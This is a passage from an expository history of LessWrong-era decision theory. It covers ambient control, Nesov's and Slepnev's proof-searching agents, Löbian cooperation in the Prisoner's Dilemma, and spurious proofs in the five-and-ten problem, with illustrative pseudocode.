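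*Ambient control* is the control an agent has over a constant program through whatever it can infer about that program from statements about its own decision. This control isn't tied to a particular location. It may act through a predictor in another building or a program that looks nothing like the agent, and the agent has to work out where. Nesov credited Yudkowsky with the idea that a decision could act through more points than the agent's "actual location", and Dai with the first scheme in which the agent infers these connections for itself.

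LessWrong's short reference entry *Ambient Decision Theory* defines the resulting theory as a variant of UDT that replaces Dai's mathematical intuition module with first-order logic. First-order logic is the standard logic of statements about all or some of the objects in a domain, and Peano arithmetic is one theory written in it. The entry also separates two parts of UDT: control over what a fixed definition turns out to define, and the refusal to update on observations when the agent can still influence the possibilities that updating would rule out.

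`agent()` takes no input, so commenters on Nesov's post asked where observations fit in. Nesov suggested that the agent's output could be a program with parameters, giving an action for each possible observation. The agent would then make a single choice of a conditional plan, without regard to what it sees. In counterfactual mugging, for instance, the plan would include "give the $100 on heads".

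Some readers doubted that "control" was the right word. In a LessWrong discussion, one of them considered a function that gives 0 or 1 according to whether the number of eyes he has open is even or odd. Its value depends on him, but he wouldn't ordinarily say that he controls an abstract function, though he would say that he controlled a light that came on whenever the number was odd. The reply was that decision theory uses a notion of control only to lay out the consequences of possible decisions so that the agent can compare them, and that anyone who cares about an abstraction needs to know how it depends on their decisions. This seems a fair answer, though it makes "control" a technical term, since the agent doesn't change the output of `world2()` from one value to another as a person switches a light on or off.

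The move to logic also had a drawback. Dai's module was supposed to assign probabilities, so it could take account of even a poor predictor, but an agent that relies on deduction cannot use a connection it cannot prove. Commenting on Nesov's post, Will_Sawin called the idea brilliant but thought the most pressing question was how to handle worlds too complicated for the agent to prove the relevant statements in reasonable time. Will_Sawin suggested "a proof system for uncertain proofs", but no such system existed. Nesov had made the inference in the toy problems explicit, but an agent in a realistic world would still need something like the module that Dai had left blank.

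### Copies in disguise

Explicit parameters still had defenders. In May 2011, during a discussion of predictors much weaker than the agent, a commenter proposed a stricter way of writing decision problems. A decision theory would read the source code of a world program and output a strategy. The world program would take this strategy as an argument and call it wherever needed, which in Newcomb's problem means once for the prediction and once for the act. The world program could not otherwise refer to the agent's choices. A predictor could simulate the strategy but could not examine the decision theory that produced it. The commenter argued that without some such restriction, one could construct for any decision theory, however ridiculous, a problem that only that theory could win.

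By this standard, `world2()` and `world3()` are badly written. They refer to the agent without receiving it as an argument, and the commenter called these references "parameters in disguise". Nesov asked how anyone could check that a world program had none. The commenter suggested giving it to a compiler, which would report an error for any undefined name. But `agent2()` could contain a complete copy of the agent's code with all its names changed. Every name would then be defined, so the compiler would report no error.

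Nesov made the example deliberately difficult. Someone copies the agent's code, renames its symbols and scrambles it. They run the result in an interpreter on an emulated computer, run that inside a web browser on another simulated computer, and scramble the whole thing again. They then put it into the world program along with a planet and a few billion people. It is hard to see how anyone could make sure that this world does not depend on the agent's action in some way that the program's parameters don't show.

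The commenter answered that the rules did not allow this, because the strategy doesn't yet exist when someone writes the world program. Nesov replied that copying an agent requires only its code. The code exists before the agent chooses a strategy, and a copy facing the same problem will choose the same one. In any case, we don't get to choose the real world.

The commenter saw the stricter format as a reorganisation. Results would carry over between formats, and underspecified puzzles would be easier to spot. This is a real advantage for puzzles, since whoever writes a puzzle knows what the predictor looks at and can pass it the strategy. But Nesov's main reply was that the format assumes what UDT was trying to work out. There may be a correct way to write the world as a function of the agent's strategy, but knowing that doesn't help an agent find it. This objection seems decisive for an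 agent that isn't given such a description of its world.

Nesov and the commenter also disagreed about which problems a theory should have to handle. The commenter complained that programs without parameters allow silly cases, such as a world that pays a dollar if and only if the source code of your decision theory, read as a number, is prime. Nesov saw no harm in this case because the payment is the same for every action, so a decision theory can consider the problem and correctly conclude that the agent's choice doesn't matter.

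Nesov's deductive agent may also miss a well-hidden scrambled copy of itself, because Rice's theorem rules out a general test for such copies. But it misses only the copies it can't connect to itself by proof, whereas substitution ignores every unmarked copy. According to a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), if the agent's formal system can prove that a scrambled world program is equivalent to the plain one, the agent can notice this, unscramble the code, and win.

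Nesov returned to the problem in a December 2011 comment on the same post. The post describes an agent whose formal system cannot rule out any of its actions. Nesov at first thought this solved a long-standing problem, because it gave a consistent theory of what follows from every possible action. Nesov then saw that one could get the same result more easily by cutting the agent out of the world and putting in an equivalent program that the formal system is too weak to analyze. But the construction was meant to help find where the agent is in the world and how the world depends on it, and anyone who could find and replace every instance of the agent would already have solved that problem.

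The same objection applies to subroutine substitution, whose first step is to mark every place where the world program calls the agent. Nesov wondered whether an agent could avoid the surgery by deciding to make itself incomprehensible to its own formal system. He was unsure whether anyone else could do this without the agent's cooperation.

### Preference as a logical theory

Perplexed, a commenter on the 2010 posts, had a different worry about world programs. Many programs compute the same function, and an agent with limited resources may be able to prove something about one of them but not about another. Perplexed therefore asked whether an agent's preferences should concern the function rather than the particular program. Nesov replied that a constant program defines a single value, and that what matters is how it defines that value. In Newcomb's problem, for example, if `agent()` returns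 1, then `world()` has the same output as a program that only returns 1,000,000, but only `world()` gives the agent something to control.

In a follow-up post in October 2010, Nesov removed the need for a world program. He started with a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC (the usual axioms of set theory), and added two symbols, A for the agent's actual action and U for the actual utility, with axioms defining each. The axioms for A come from the agent's program. The axioms for U can come from a world program but don't have to, because the agent never runs the world program. It only proves things about it, which is possible for anything that has axioms. The outcome could be a real number or an infinite set.

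Nesov calls the definition of U the agent's *preference*. It replaces both the list of world programs and the utility function in Dai's version. A moral argument now has the form "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000". The agent also needs a list of actions in a form it can carry out directly. It can perform action 1 or action 2, but the instruction "perform A" is useless to it, since A means whatever it will do.

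Within this framework, Nesov could say exactly what it means to recover a dependence. A *utility function*, in Nesov's sense, is a function F that meets two conditions:

- The agent can prove that F(A) = U.
- For each possible action X, the agent can prove that F(X) equals some particular possible utility.

In Newcomb's problem, the function with F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000 meets both conditions. The second condition excludes trivial cases, such as the function that gives U for every action, and it also excludes `world3()`. The agent can prove that `world3(agent())` equals the actual utility, so `world3()` meets the first condition. But to prove the value of `world3(1)`, the agent would need to know what `agent2()` returns, and it can't know that before deciding. Nesov's definition therefore excludes the misleading function without anyone having to point out the hidden predictor.

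The agent can have only one such function over its possible actions. If F and G both met the conditions but gave different values for some possible action X, the agent could prove that A = X implies both U = F(X) and U = G(X). This is a contradiction, which the agent normally can't derive from a possible action. So the utility function it finds describes the only way that utility depends on its action, as far as its proofs go. Ordinary decision theory takes such a function as given, but Nesov treats finding it as most of the problem.

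Once the agent has proved a moral argument for each action, it could even discard the original definition of U. One of these arguments must concern the action the agent actually takes, so the arguments and the definition of A together determine U just as fully. A commenter asked why anyone would want to discard the definition, since the agent reasons from the original axioms. Nesov replied that doing so shows what deliberation achieves. The agent begins with separate definitions of its action and its utility, and ends with its utility expressed in terms of its action.

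The more abstract setting widens what an agent might control to anything with a definition, even if no part of it is a physical process. Nesov added that some definitions are constant with respect to a given agent, meaning they lead to the same outcome for every action. Drescher's digit of pi would be one of these for an agent that sets its observation aside.

When Nesov first mentioned the plan to use theories, Perplexed welcomed it as less arbitrary than choosing a program. But Perplexed pointed out that one still had to choose among deductive systems, and Nesov left that choice open.

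A commenter on the October post suggested bringing a parameter back. The real world could still contain the agent, but the agent would model it as a function `world(X)`, where X ranges over possible agents. The agent would prove that the best possible X takes some action, then take that action itself. The commenter saw two advantages. The agent could prove things about its own decision without running into contradictions, and the principle of maximising utility would become part of what it reasons about, whereas Nesov had needed a separate rule for choosing among moral arguments. The suggestion has some merit, because "`world(X)` returns 1,000" can be plainly true of an agent X that takes both boxes, even if the real agent takes one.

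But someone has to write `world(X)`, and the best X depends on which calls in `world2()` they replace. If X replaces only `agent()`, the prediction stays fixed and the best X takes both boxes. If X also replaces `agent2()`, the best X takes only box B. The agent may be able to prove that `agent()` and `agent2()` have the same output, but that proof is about the two actual programs and doesn't determine what the predictor would return if a different agent replaced `agent()`.

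## 2010: an agent that searches for proofs about its own actions

Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, had specified an agent that deduces the consequences of its own decision before Nesov described one. He published the specification in two posts in the summer of 2010. The program in the July post plays the Prisoner's Dilemma by looking for one particular proof. The program in the August post looks for proofs about all its possible actions and takes the action with the highest proved utility.

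### Cooperation through Löb's theorem

Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) poses two puzzles. In the first, a program A has access to its own source code and checks every possible proof up to some enormous length. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that A returns 1, and 0 otherwise. Some readers expected 0, because proving that A returns 1 seems to require first proving that A returns 1, and so on.

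Slepnev answers that A returns 1. A's code guarantees that A returns 1 if there is a short enough proof that it does, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and A finds it.

The second puzzle has two programs, A and B, each of which knows both source codes. Here 1 means cooperate and 0 means defect. A works like this:

```
def A():
    for proof in all_proofs(max_length=LIMIT):
        if proof proves "A() == B()":
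            return 1      # cooperate
    return 0              # defect
```

B is similar but may use a different formal system and a different length limit. The rule is Slepnev's version of a strategy that Yudkowsky had proposed, which was roughly to cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Until then, people could make this strategy work only by having each program check that the other had the same source code. Two AIs with different designers would fail that check. Slepnev's programs cooperate anyway:

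1. Let E be the statement that A and B return the same value. If both programs find proofs of E, both return 1, so E is true.
2. One can see this by reading the two programs, so both formal systems can prove "if both systems prove E, then E".
3. The proof of Löb's theorem still works with "both systems prove" in place of "PA proves", so both systems prove E.
4. Each program finds its proof of E and returns 1.

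Slepnev had been studying logic for four days and called the proof tentative. One worry was that it might be too long for the programs to find, since they stop searching at some point and the usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't limit a proof's length. Slepnev set the limit at 3^^^^3, which is far too large to write out in digits but can be named in six characters. A proof about the search can name the limit without carrying out the search, so it can be fairly short. Slepnev guessed that a length of about 10,000 would be enough.

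Finding the proof by brute force would still mean trying about 2^10,000 candidates. One commenter estimated that a home computer could search up to a length of about 50, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500. Slepnev replied that A could try quicker methods first, as long as it fell back on the full search when they failed. B would only have to prove that those methods either made A return 1 or led to the full search, not that they were any good.

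Slepnev had only a rough argument that all the lengths stayed within the limit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) later proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and showed that bounded proof-searching agents cooperate with themselves. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* showed that the theorem is not essential for searches with no length limit, by giving five closely related alternatives.

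### Playing against a program that always defects

A commenter objected that the rule has no consistent outcome against a program that always returns 0. If A also returns 0, the two outputs match, which is A's condition for cooperating.

Slepnev answered that A defects. A cooperates only if it finds a proof that it returns the same value as its opponent. But then A would return 1 and the opponent 0, so the proof's conclusion would be false, which is impossible in a sound system. So A finds no proof and returns 0. The two programs therefore do return the same value, and PA can prove this by following A's whole search step by step. But that proof is far longer than the limit, so A never reaches it.

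A can't take Slepnev's shortcut, because the shortcut assumes that A's formal system proves no falsehoods. By Gödel's second theorem, the system can't prove even its own consistency. Many of the mistakes in the discussion came from assuming that A could rule out such falsehoods. One reader suggested that if A's search fails, B must be about to defect too, so the two outputs match and A may as well return 1. Slepnev pointed out that A can't infer this without assuming that B's proof checker is correct. The amended program would also return 1 against every opponent, including those that always defect.

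### Why the July program does not maximise utility

A's code does not include the game's payoffs. Suppose its opponent always cooperates. If A proves that the two outputs match, it returns 1, which means it cooperates, and the outputs do match. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, so A cooperates. With the payoffs given earlier, A receives 2 instead of the 3 it would get by defecting.

In the comments on *AI cooperation in practice*, Nesov tried to account for the payoffs. His program would list the possible outcomes from best to worst for itself. It would first look for a proof that it defects and the other player cooperates, an outcome worth 3, and defect if it found one. Failing that, it would look for a proof that both cooperate, an outcome worth 2, and cooperate if it found one. Otherwise it would defect. This program takes advantage of an opponent that always cooperates.

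Another commenter spotted a difficulty that arises when the program plays against one like itself. Applying Löb's theorem requires a proof that if the second search succeeds, both players cooperate. But the program reaches the second search only if the first one fails, and a formal system generally has no short proof that it fails to prove something. The proposed repair was to give the first search a much lower limit on proof length. A proof in the second search could then be long enough to check that every candidate from the first search fails. The length needed for this grows exponentially with the first limit.

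### The August algorithm

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* dispenses with the list of outcomes to aim for. The new program looks for any theorem that links one of its actions to a utility. In pseudocode:

```
def agent():
    best_action = 0                  # used if the search finds nothing
    best_utility = -infinity
    for proof in all_proofs(max_length=LIMIT):
        if proof proves "agent() == A implies world() == U"
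                for some particular integers A and U:
            if U > best_utility:
                best_action = A
                best_utility = U
    return best_action
```

The program has the source code of both `agent()` and `world()`, so it can write out the statements it is looking for. It always halts, even if `world()` is a game between two copies of it, because it doesn't run `world()` or call itself. It goes through a finite list of strings and checks whether each one is a valid proof. One commenter had expected such a game to run for ever, with each copy simulating the other.

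In Newcomb's problem, the agent soon proves that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and that returning 2 yields 1,000. Both proofs use only the text of `world()`, not the details of how `agent()` works. The agent then continues searching up to the length limit and returns 1 if it finds no theorem with a higher utility.

That "if" needs an argument, because one of the two theorems has a false antecedent, and a false antecedent implies anything. The argument must explain why the search won't also find a proof that returning 2 yields a billion.

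Let *x* be the action that the agent returns, and *U* the highest utility in the theorems it found. The agent returns *x* because it proved that if `agent()` returns *x*, then `world()` returns *U*. Returning *x* makes the antecedent true, so if the formal system is sound, `world()` returns *U*, and the agent always receives the highest utility in any theorem it finds. In Newcomb's problem, one of those theorems gives a utility of 1,000,000, so the agent receives at least that. `world()` returns that much only if `agent()` returns 1, so the agent returns 1. If the agent found a proof that returning 2 yields a billion, it would return 2 and receive 1,000. The theorem would then be false, so a sound system can't prove it.

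### Why untaken actions appear to have consistent consequences

The argument so far protects the agent's choice. Slepnev also claimed something about the action the agent doesn't take: although returning 2 is logically impossible for this agent, the agent never notices. Nesov later illustrated the point by supposing that the agent proves both of these:

- If `agent()` returns 2, then `world()` returns 1,000.
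- If `agent()` returns 2, then `world()` returns 2,000.

`world()` can't return both numbers, so together the theorems imply that `agent()` doesn't return 2. By the principle of explosion, the agent can then prove that returning 2 yields 5,000,000, or any other number. It would find one of these theorems in which the utility is above 1,000,000 and return 2. But its formal system has proved that `agent()` doesn't return 2, so it would have proved a falsehood.

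A sound system therefore can't prove two different utilities for an untaken action, at least not by short proofs. It can't prove two for the action taken either, since both would have to be true. The agent gets one utility for each action, as if each utility described a world that might have existed. Nesov's uniqueness result for utility functions depends on this.

The argument assumes, among other things, that the formal system is sound and that the agent searches all the way to the limit. Consistency would be enough here instead of soundness, because both `agent()` and `world()` halt. If the agent stopped as soon as it had one theorem for each action, it might never find the theorems with absurdly high utilities that would have made it take a refuted action. In 2011 and 2012 others worked out how badly an agent that stops early can choose.

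The extra steps must also fit within the length limit. Suppose the two proofs about returning 2 have lengths *m* and *n*, and deriving a theorem with a payoff above 1,000,000 from the contradiction takes *c* more symbols. The agent is sure to find this theorem only if *m* + *n* + *c* is within the limit. If the correct theorem has a short proof, as in Newcomb's problem, *m* is small, and the argument could fail only for a rival theorem whose proof nearly reaches the limit. Such a rival would not change the outcome in Newcomb's problem, because the agent would still find the theorem with a payoff of 1,000,000, and soundness would still rule out any false theorem with a higher payoff.

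A commenter also pointed out that the consequences the search finds can be consistent without being correct. Suppose it finds that returning 1 yields 5 and that returning 2 yields 1,000. The argument shows that the agent will return 2 and receive 1,000, but not that it would have received 5 had it returned 1. The commenter thought that this second claim had no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found the theorem. In Newcomb's problem, we trust the figure of 1,000 for taking both boxes because we can see that its proof follows the workings of `world()`, but the algorithm doesn't check how a proof reaches its conclusion.

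### What the agent cannot prove about itself

One reader understood the argument that the agent finds one utility for each action and returns 1, but was still puzzled. The agent knows its own code, so why can't it use the same argument to conclude that it doesn't return 2, and then prove that returning 2 yields a billion?

The argument assumes that the agent's formal system is consistent. After finding the two theorems, the agent would have to show that the rest of the search contains no proof of a higher utility for returning 2. An inconsistent system would contain such a proof, and the agent can't prove that its system is consistent. It could in principle check every proof up to the limit and confirm that none reaches a contradiction, but writing out that check would take far more symbols than the limit allows. Slepnev doubted that there was a much shorter way.

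A comment on Nesov's September post reaches the same conclusion by contradiction. Suppose the agent found a proof that it returns 1, with enough room below the limit to extend it. It could then prove that it doesn't return 2, and from that prove that returning 2 yields an enormous utility. It would then return 2, contrary to what it had proved. So a sound agent of this kind can't prove which action it will take, except perhaps by a proof too close to the limit to extend. An outside observer who trusts PA can predict the action in a few lines.

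Another commenter tried to write the agent's goal into its axioms, with a rule that if one action implies a higher utility than another, the agent does not take the worse one. Although this rule is true of the agent, Nesov showed that adding it as an axiom leads to a contradiction. In Newcomb's problem, the two theorems and the new axiom imply that the agent does not return 2. It is then vacuously true that returning 2 yields 1,000,000,000. Since returning 1 yields only 1,000,000, the same axiom implies that the agent does not return 1 either. Nesov concluded that the rule for choosing between actions belongs in the agent's program, not in the theory it reasons with. The agent may know that it maximises utility, but it can't use this to work out how the outcome depends on its decision.

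This ignorance protects an agent acting alone but causes trouble when two such agents meet. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exact copies can quickly prove that they return the same value, because their program text is identical. Each then proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, and cooperates. A commenter hoped that Löb's theorem would again supply the proof of equality when the programs differ. If there is a proof that both agents return the same value, the argument went, then each finds the utilities 2 and 1 and cooperates, which makes the values equal.

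Slepnev pointed out that the last step can't be proved in PA. PA can't rule out that an agent that has found those two utilities will also find a proof that defecting yields 42, and defect. The July program cooperates if a certain proof exists, which is easy to reason about in PA. The August program cooperates only if there is no proof that defecting yields more, and PA has no short proofs of that kind of fact. So the July program cooperates with differently written partners but ignores utility, while the August program maximises utility but may be unable to cooperate with them. Slepnev expected even slightly unequal payoffs to make this problem worse.

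Slepnev drew on the difference again in a 2012 comment on Nisan's *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012). Nisan had used Löb's theorem to prove something about an agent's behaviour. Slepnev thought the theorem shouldn't be needed, and guessed that Nisan had defined the agent asymmetrically, like the July program. The July program treats cooperation as a special case, which it chooses if it finds a proof, whereas the August program applies the same test to every action.

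### What the search adds to replacing the calls

Several readers suspected that the proof search was unnecessary. One suggested that the agent could write small programs that each always return the same number (1, 2, and so on), run the world with each, and copy the most successful. Slepnev had said that most proofs of "if I did X, utility would be U" require only finding the calls to the agent in `world()`, not examining the agent's own code. Benja Fallenstein asked what the algorithm adds, in worlds like that, over replacing every call with a constant, running the result, and choosing the best constant.

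Slepnev replied that proof search adds "admittedly, not much" to substitution. If `world()` calls another program, `agent2()`, that provably returns the same value as `agent()`, the proof search will detect this and substitution won't. Otherwise the two methods agree, and substitution takes far less computation. In Newcomb's problem, substitution runs two very short programs, while the proof search goes through every string up to the limit. Fallenstein doubted that anyone could run the search even on this toy problem, and Slepnev agreed that it was completely impractical.

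The exception matters more than Slepnev's answer suggested, since a month later Nesov used such a case, `world2()`, as the main argument against substitution. But in August Slepnev was addressing a common worry about deterministic agents, that one with complete knowledge of itself would see that it can take only one action, and so couldn't sensibly compare that action with others. He described a program that has its own complete source code and unlimited computing time and still compares its actions without contradiction. Substitution doesn't settle this worry, because it avoids reasoning about the real agent.

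Fallenstein's deeper reservation was that in Slepnev's algorithm, "what would happen if I did X" depends on what this particular agent can prove. Fallenstein had hoped for a standard like the one in the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Each route has a definite length regardless of which program searches for it, so one can judge a quick, rough method by how close it comes to the best possible route. Slepnev answered that we, unlike the agent, can see where `world()` ends and `agent()` begins, so we can put different agents into the same world and compare what the world returns. This lets a designer rank agents, but it doesn't define the agent's own "if" independently of what the agent can prove.

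An agent with a realistic limit on proof length may also find no theorems. Slepnev suggested it could then return 0 or pick an action at random. One commenter proposed that the agent also collect theorems that depend on an unproved assumption X, of the form "if X is true and I take action A, then utility is U". It would give more weight to theorems with shorter assumptions and add up the results for each action. Slepnev replied that X could be "false", which is very short and implies any utility. The commenter conceded that the method didn't work as intended.

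### Worlds that look inside the agent

Slepnev claimed good results only for worlds that depend only on the value the agent returns. A commenter on the August post distinguished three kinds of world. In the first, the outcome can depend on the agent's code and the intermediate steps of running it, as well as on its answer. In the second, the agent writes down a number, and the outcome can depend on its handwriting. In the third, the outcome depends only on the number. Slepnev confirmed that the algorithm was for the third kind.

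If `world()` can inspect source code or measure running time, no agent can do well in every world, because someone could write a world that recognises that agent and penalises it. The August agent might still prove what follows from each of its possible outputs in such a world and choose the best of them. But another program might do better with the same output, and the agent can't make up the difference by returning a different value. When running time matters, the agent may also be unable to prove how long its own search will take, because the proof would exceed the limit.

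Slepnev's unfinished definition of a "fair" problem includes Newcomb's problem but excludes the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who only predicts the other's move has no reason to cooperate. Every method Slepnev knew for getting two programs to cooperate, whether by comparing source code or by Löb's theorem, required each program to examine how the other decides.

The August post defines "could" only for the agent's own actions. Slepnev warned that if agent A tried to reason about agent B in the same way, it would fail miserably. If A proves that B returns 1, it can also prove that if B returned 2, the world would return a billion, or anything else. An agent that proved something like this about its own action would take that action, so a sound system never lets it find such a proof. But B doesn't act on A's proofs, so nothing prevents A from proving absurd consequences of actions B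 won't take.

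## 2011 to 2012: valid proofs that lead to bad choices

Slepnev's August 2010 agent chooses well because it searches all the way to a fixed limit on proof length. But the programmer has to supply that limit. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev called it a "magic constant", since nobody can derive it from the world program alone. If the agent instead searches for as long as it needs and stops once it has proofs that rank its actions, a valid proof can lead it to reject the better of two actions.

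The standard example is the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets:

```
def world():
    return 10 if agent() == 10 else 5
```

An agent choosing between $5 and $10 should take the $10. But suppose it proves that taking the $5 yields 5 and that taking the $10 yields 0. It then takes the $5, and the statement "if `agent()` returns 10, `world()` returns 0" is true because the agent doesn't return 10. A *spurious proof* is a valid proof that an action has some outcome, where the conclusion holds only because the agent doesn't take the action.

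Any reasonable proof system has plenty of spurious proofs, because a long enough proof can retrace the agent's whole run and refute the action it didn't take. The difficulty is to stop the agent from finding such a proof before it acts. Commenters on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, which Slepnev posted in March 2012, doubted that this was a real danger, and one objection was that a sound system wouldn't produce spurious proofs.

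A spurious proof may be the only reason an action looks worse, so it can affect the decision. This answers another objection, that spurious proofs can't affect the decision because they only concern an action that looked worse.

### Deriving the bad proof

It remains to show that an agent could actually find such a proof in time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) does this for an agent that seems cautious, because it takes the $10 unless it finds a reason not to:

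```
def agent():
    for proof in all_proofs(max_length=LIMIT):
        if proof proves "agent() == 5 implies world() == x, and
                         agent() == 10 implies world() == y"
                for some x and y in {0, 5, 10} with x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

Let P be the statement "if `agent()` returns 5, `world()` returns 5, and if `agent()` returns 10, `world()` returns 0".

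1. Suppose P has a proof within the limit. The agent finds it, or finds another proof that ranks the $5 higher, and returns 5.
2. `world()` then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is true because its antecedent is false.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. Peano arithmetic (PA) can establish this from the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
5. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

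Because the search has a limit, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives one, based on Critch's. Suppose a formal system proves, for every limit *k* above some number, that a certain statement is true if it has a proof within *k*. Then the statement has a proof within *k* for every large enough *k*. Critch assumed that the system can confirm any proof with a second proof whose length grows only linearly with the length of the first. The newer paper shows that polynomial growth is enough.

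Searching for longer therefore doesn't help this agent. With a small limit it may find nothing and take the $10 by default, but with a large enough limit it always takes the $5. It also hasn't made a logical mistake that it could later correct, since both halves of P are true.

### What the agent must know about its search

*Embedded Agency* concedes that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent can return 5 only after finding a proof and returns 10 only by default. Every proof it might act on therefore leads to the same action. The MIRI paper *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives the derivation for an agent that treats its actions alike. For each action, this agent looks for a proof that the action yields some utility and keeps the first one it finds. It then takes the action with the highest proven utility.

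Suppose PA proves that this agent takes the $5. Then PA also proves that it doesn't take the $10, and so that taking the $10 yields 0. If the agent finds the proof that the $5 yields 5, and finds the proof that the $10 yields 0 before any proof that the $10 yields 10, it takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves outright that the agent takes the $5, and the agent does take it.

This argument twice assumes that the agent finds a proof if one exists. To justify this, PA must be able to prove that the search would reach a proof that taking the $10 yields 0, if there is one, before any proof of another utility. Without such a condition, swapping the two bills in the argument would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. A LessWrong post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that the usual derivation does not distinguish "provable" from "found by this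 particular search". The objection is fair for any version that leaves out the search order, but it does not apply to the rigged agent, because that agent finds any proof within its limit and every proof it acts on leads to the same action.

An agent that tries short proofs first takes the $10 in this problem, because it can prove both correct payoffs from the text of `world()` in a few lines.

### A malicious proof searcher

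*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which Slepnev posted on 25 March 2012, credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Nesov and the LessWrong user orthonormal had asked for a formal example. Fallenstein (2013) returned to the subject in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, which considers agents that take an action only after proving that it achieves a goal.

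Slepnev's agent receives a proof from outside and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides in some other way. In the first version, the proof had to be about what the agent does when given that very proof. This can't work, because the proof would have to contain its own complete text and more besides. Slepnev therefore added a program that produces the proof, so that the proof can refer to it by its code. With the names changed, the repaired version is:

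```
def world():
    return 5 if agent(searcher()) == 1 else 10

def agent(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof of
            "agent(searcher()) == a implies world() == u, and
             agent(searcher()) != a implies world() <= u"
            for some a and u:
        return a
    else:
        decide in some other way
```

Let X be the statement that `agent(searcher())` returning 1 implies a utility of 5, and returning anything else implies a utility of at most 5. The second half is wrong as a claim about what would happen, since returning 2 would yield 10. `searcher()` goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it. Quining lets X and `searcher()` refer to each other.

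If X is provable, `searcher()` finds a proof, and the agent accepts it and returns 1. The utility is then 5, and the second half of X is true because its antecedent is false. This reasoning can be formalized in the system, so the system proves "if X is provable, then X" and, by Löb's theorem, X itself. The search therefore succeeds, and the agent returns 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

In the comments, Nesov explained why this searcher is dangerous. An ordinary search accepts any proof it finds, including the natural proof that returning 2 is better. `searcher()` ignores natural proofs and keeps looking until it finds a spurious one, whose conclusion is true because the agent would act on it. Nesov remarked that an adviser built this way could argue an agent into doing anything. Checking the advice for errors doesn't protect the agent, because the proof is valid.

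### Could a sensible search be fooled?

Just before the post appeared, orthonormal had suggested that an opponent could plant a trap in its own source code. An agent's proof search might follow the most promising line first, as a chess program does. The opponent's code could then include the ingredients of a sentence that asserts its own provability, leading the search to an easy spurious conclusion before it reached the genuine one. It wasn't clear how a sentence in the code could do this, and orthonormal admitted that the idea was speculative. Nesov then reported Slepnev's proof and told orthonormal that the suggestion had been right.

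However, Slepnev's example needs a searcher designed to mislead. orthonormal next considered an agent that goes through proofs in order of length and acts on the first one that shows some action to be best, and asked whether somebody could write a world program that guaranteed a particular spurious proof would come first. Slepnev didn't know whether this was possible.

A commenter called gRR made several attempts. The recurring obstacle was that Löb's theorem requires a proof of "if the spurious statement is provable, it is true". If this agent might find another proof first and act on that, the spurious statement could be provable and still false. One of gRR's world programs searched for a proof of the spurious statement and changed the payoffs once it found one. gRR withdrew this example after noticing that the statement would be provable whatever agent was playing, so the world would never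 offer the better payoff.

In gRR's last attempt, the world program looks for a proof that the agent returns 1, using PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. If it finds one, returning 1 yields 5 and anything else yields 0. If it doesn't, returning 2 yields 10. orthonormal thought gRR had proved the point. But gRR's argument assumes that a statement ranking action 1 strictly above the others rules out any statement that another action is best, and Slepnev gave a counterexample. Suppose the agent returns 2 and gets 0. Then it is true that if the agent returns 1 it gets 1, and if it returns anything else it gets less. It is also true that if the agent returns 2 it gets 0, and if it returns anything else it gets at most 0. In gRR's world, an agent that returns 2 after the world program has found its proof does get 0, so the objection applies to the case that the argument depends on. gRR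 never answered it.

Slepnev thought an agent could also be fooled by accident. Suppose `world()` performs a long computation before returning 10. The natural proof that the agent should return 2 must then account for that computation, while the spurious proof doesn't need to and stays about as short as before. A proof searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might return 1, which would be correct, but for a spurious reason.

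*Embedded Agency* states the danger more firmly. It says that if somebody replaces the world program with an equivalent one that is harder to predict, the shortest proof will bypass the complicated part and be spurious. It doesn't derive this, and a derivation would have to show that no genuine proof comes first, which is the step where gRR got stuck. The warning is plausible, but Slepnev's theorem about the malicious searcher doesn't establish it.

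### Predicting an agent from its search order

Benson-Tilsen found an exact answer for a simpler kind of search. The agent has a *provability oracle*, an idealised device that reports whether PA proves a given statement, however long the proof. For each action, the agent has a list of the possible utilities in a fixed order. It checks these in turn with the oracle and records the first one that PA proves the action leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility, choosing the higher-numbered action in a tie. The world's payoff depends only on the action, and PA can prove the correct payoff for each action.

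For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first utility on the action's list. If PA also proves a payoff other than the true one, it refutes the action and so proves every utility for it, and the agent records the first on the list. So the true payoffs and the first entries determine what the agent does, for any finite number of actions.

In the five-and-ten problem, let the possible utilities be 0, 5 and 10, and suppose the agent takes the $10 in a tie. The agent takes the $5 if its list for the $10 starts with 0 and its list for the $5 starts with 5 or 10. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

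To see why, suppose the list for the $10 starts with 0 and the list for the $5 starts with 5. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and so it wouldn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

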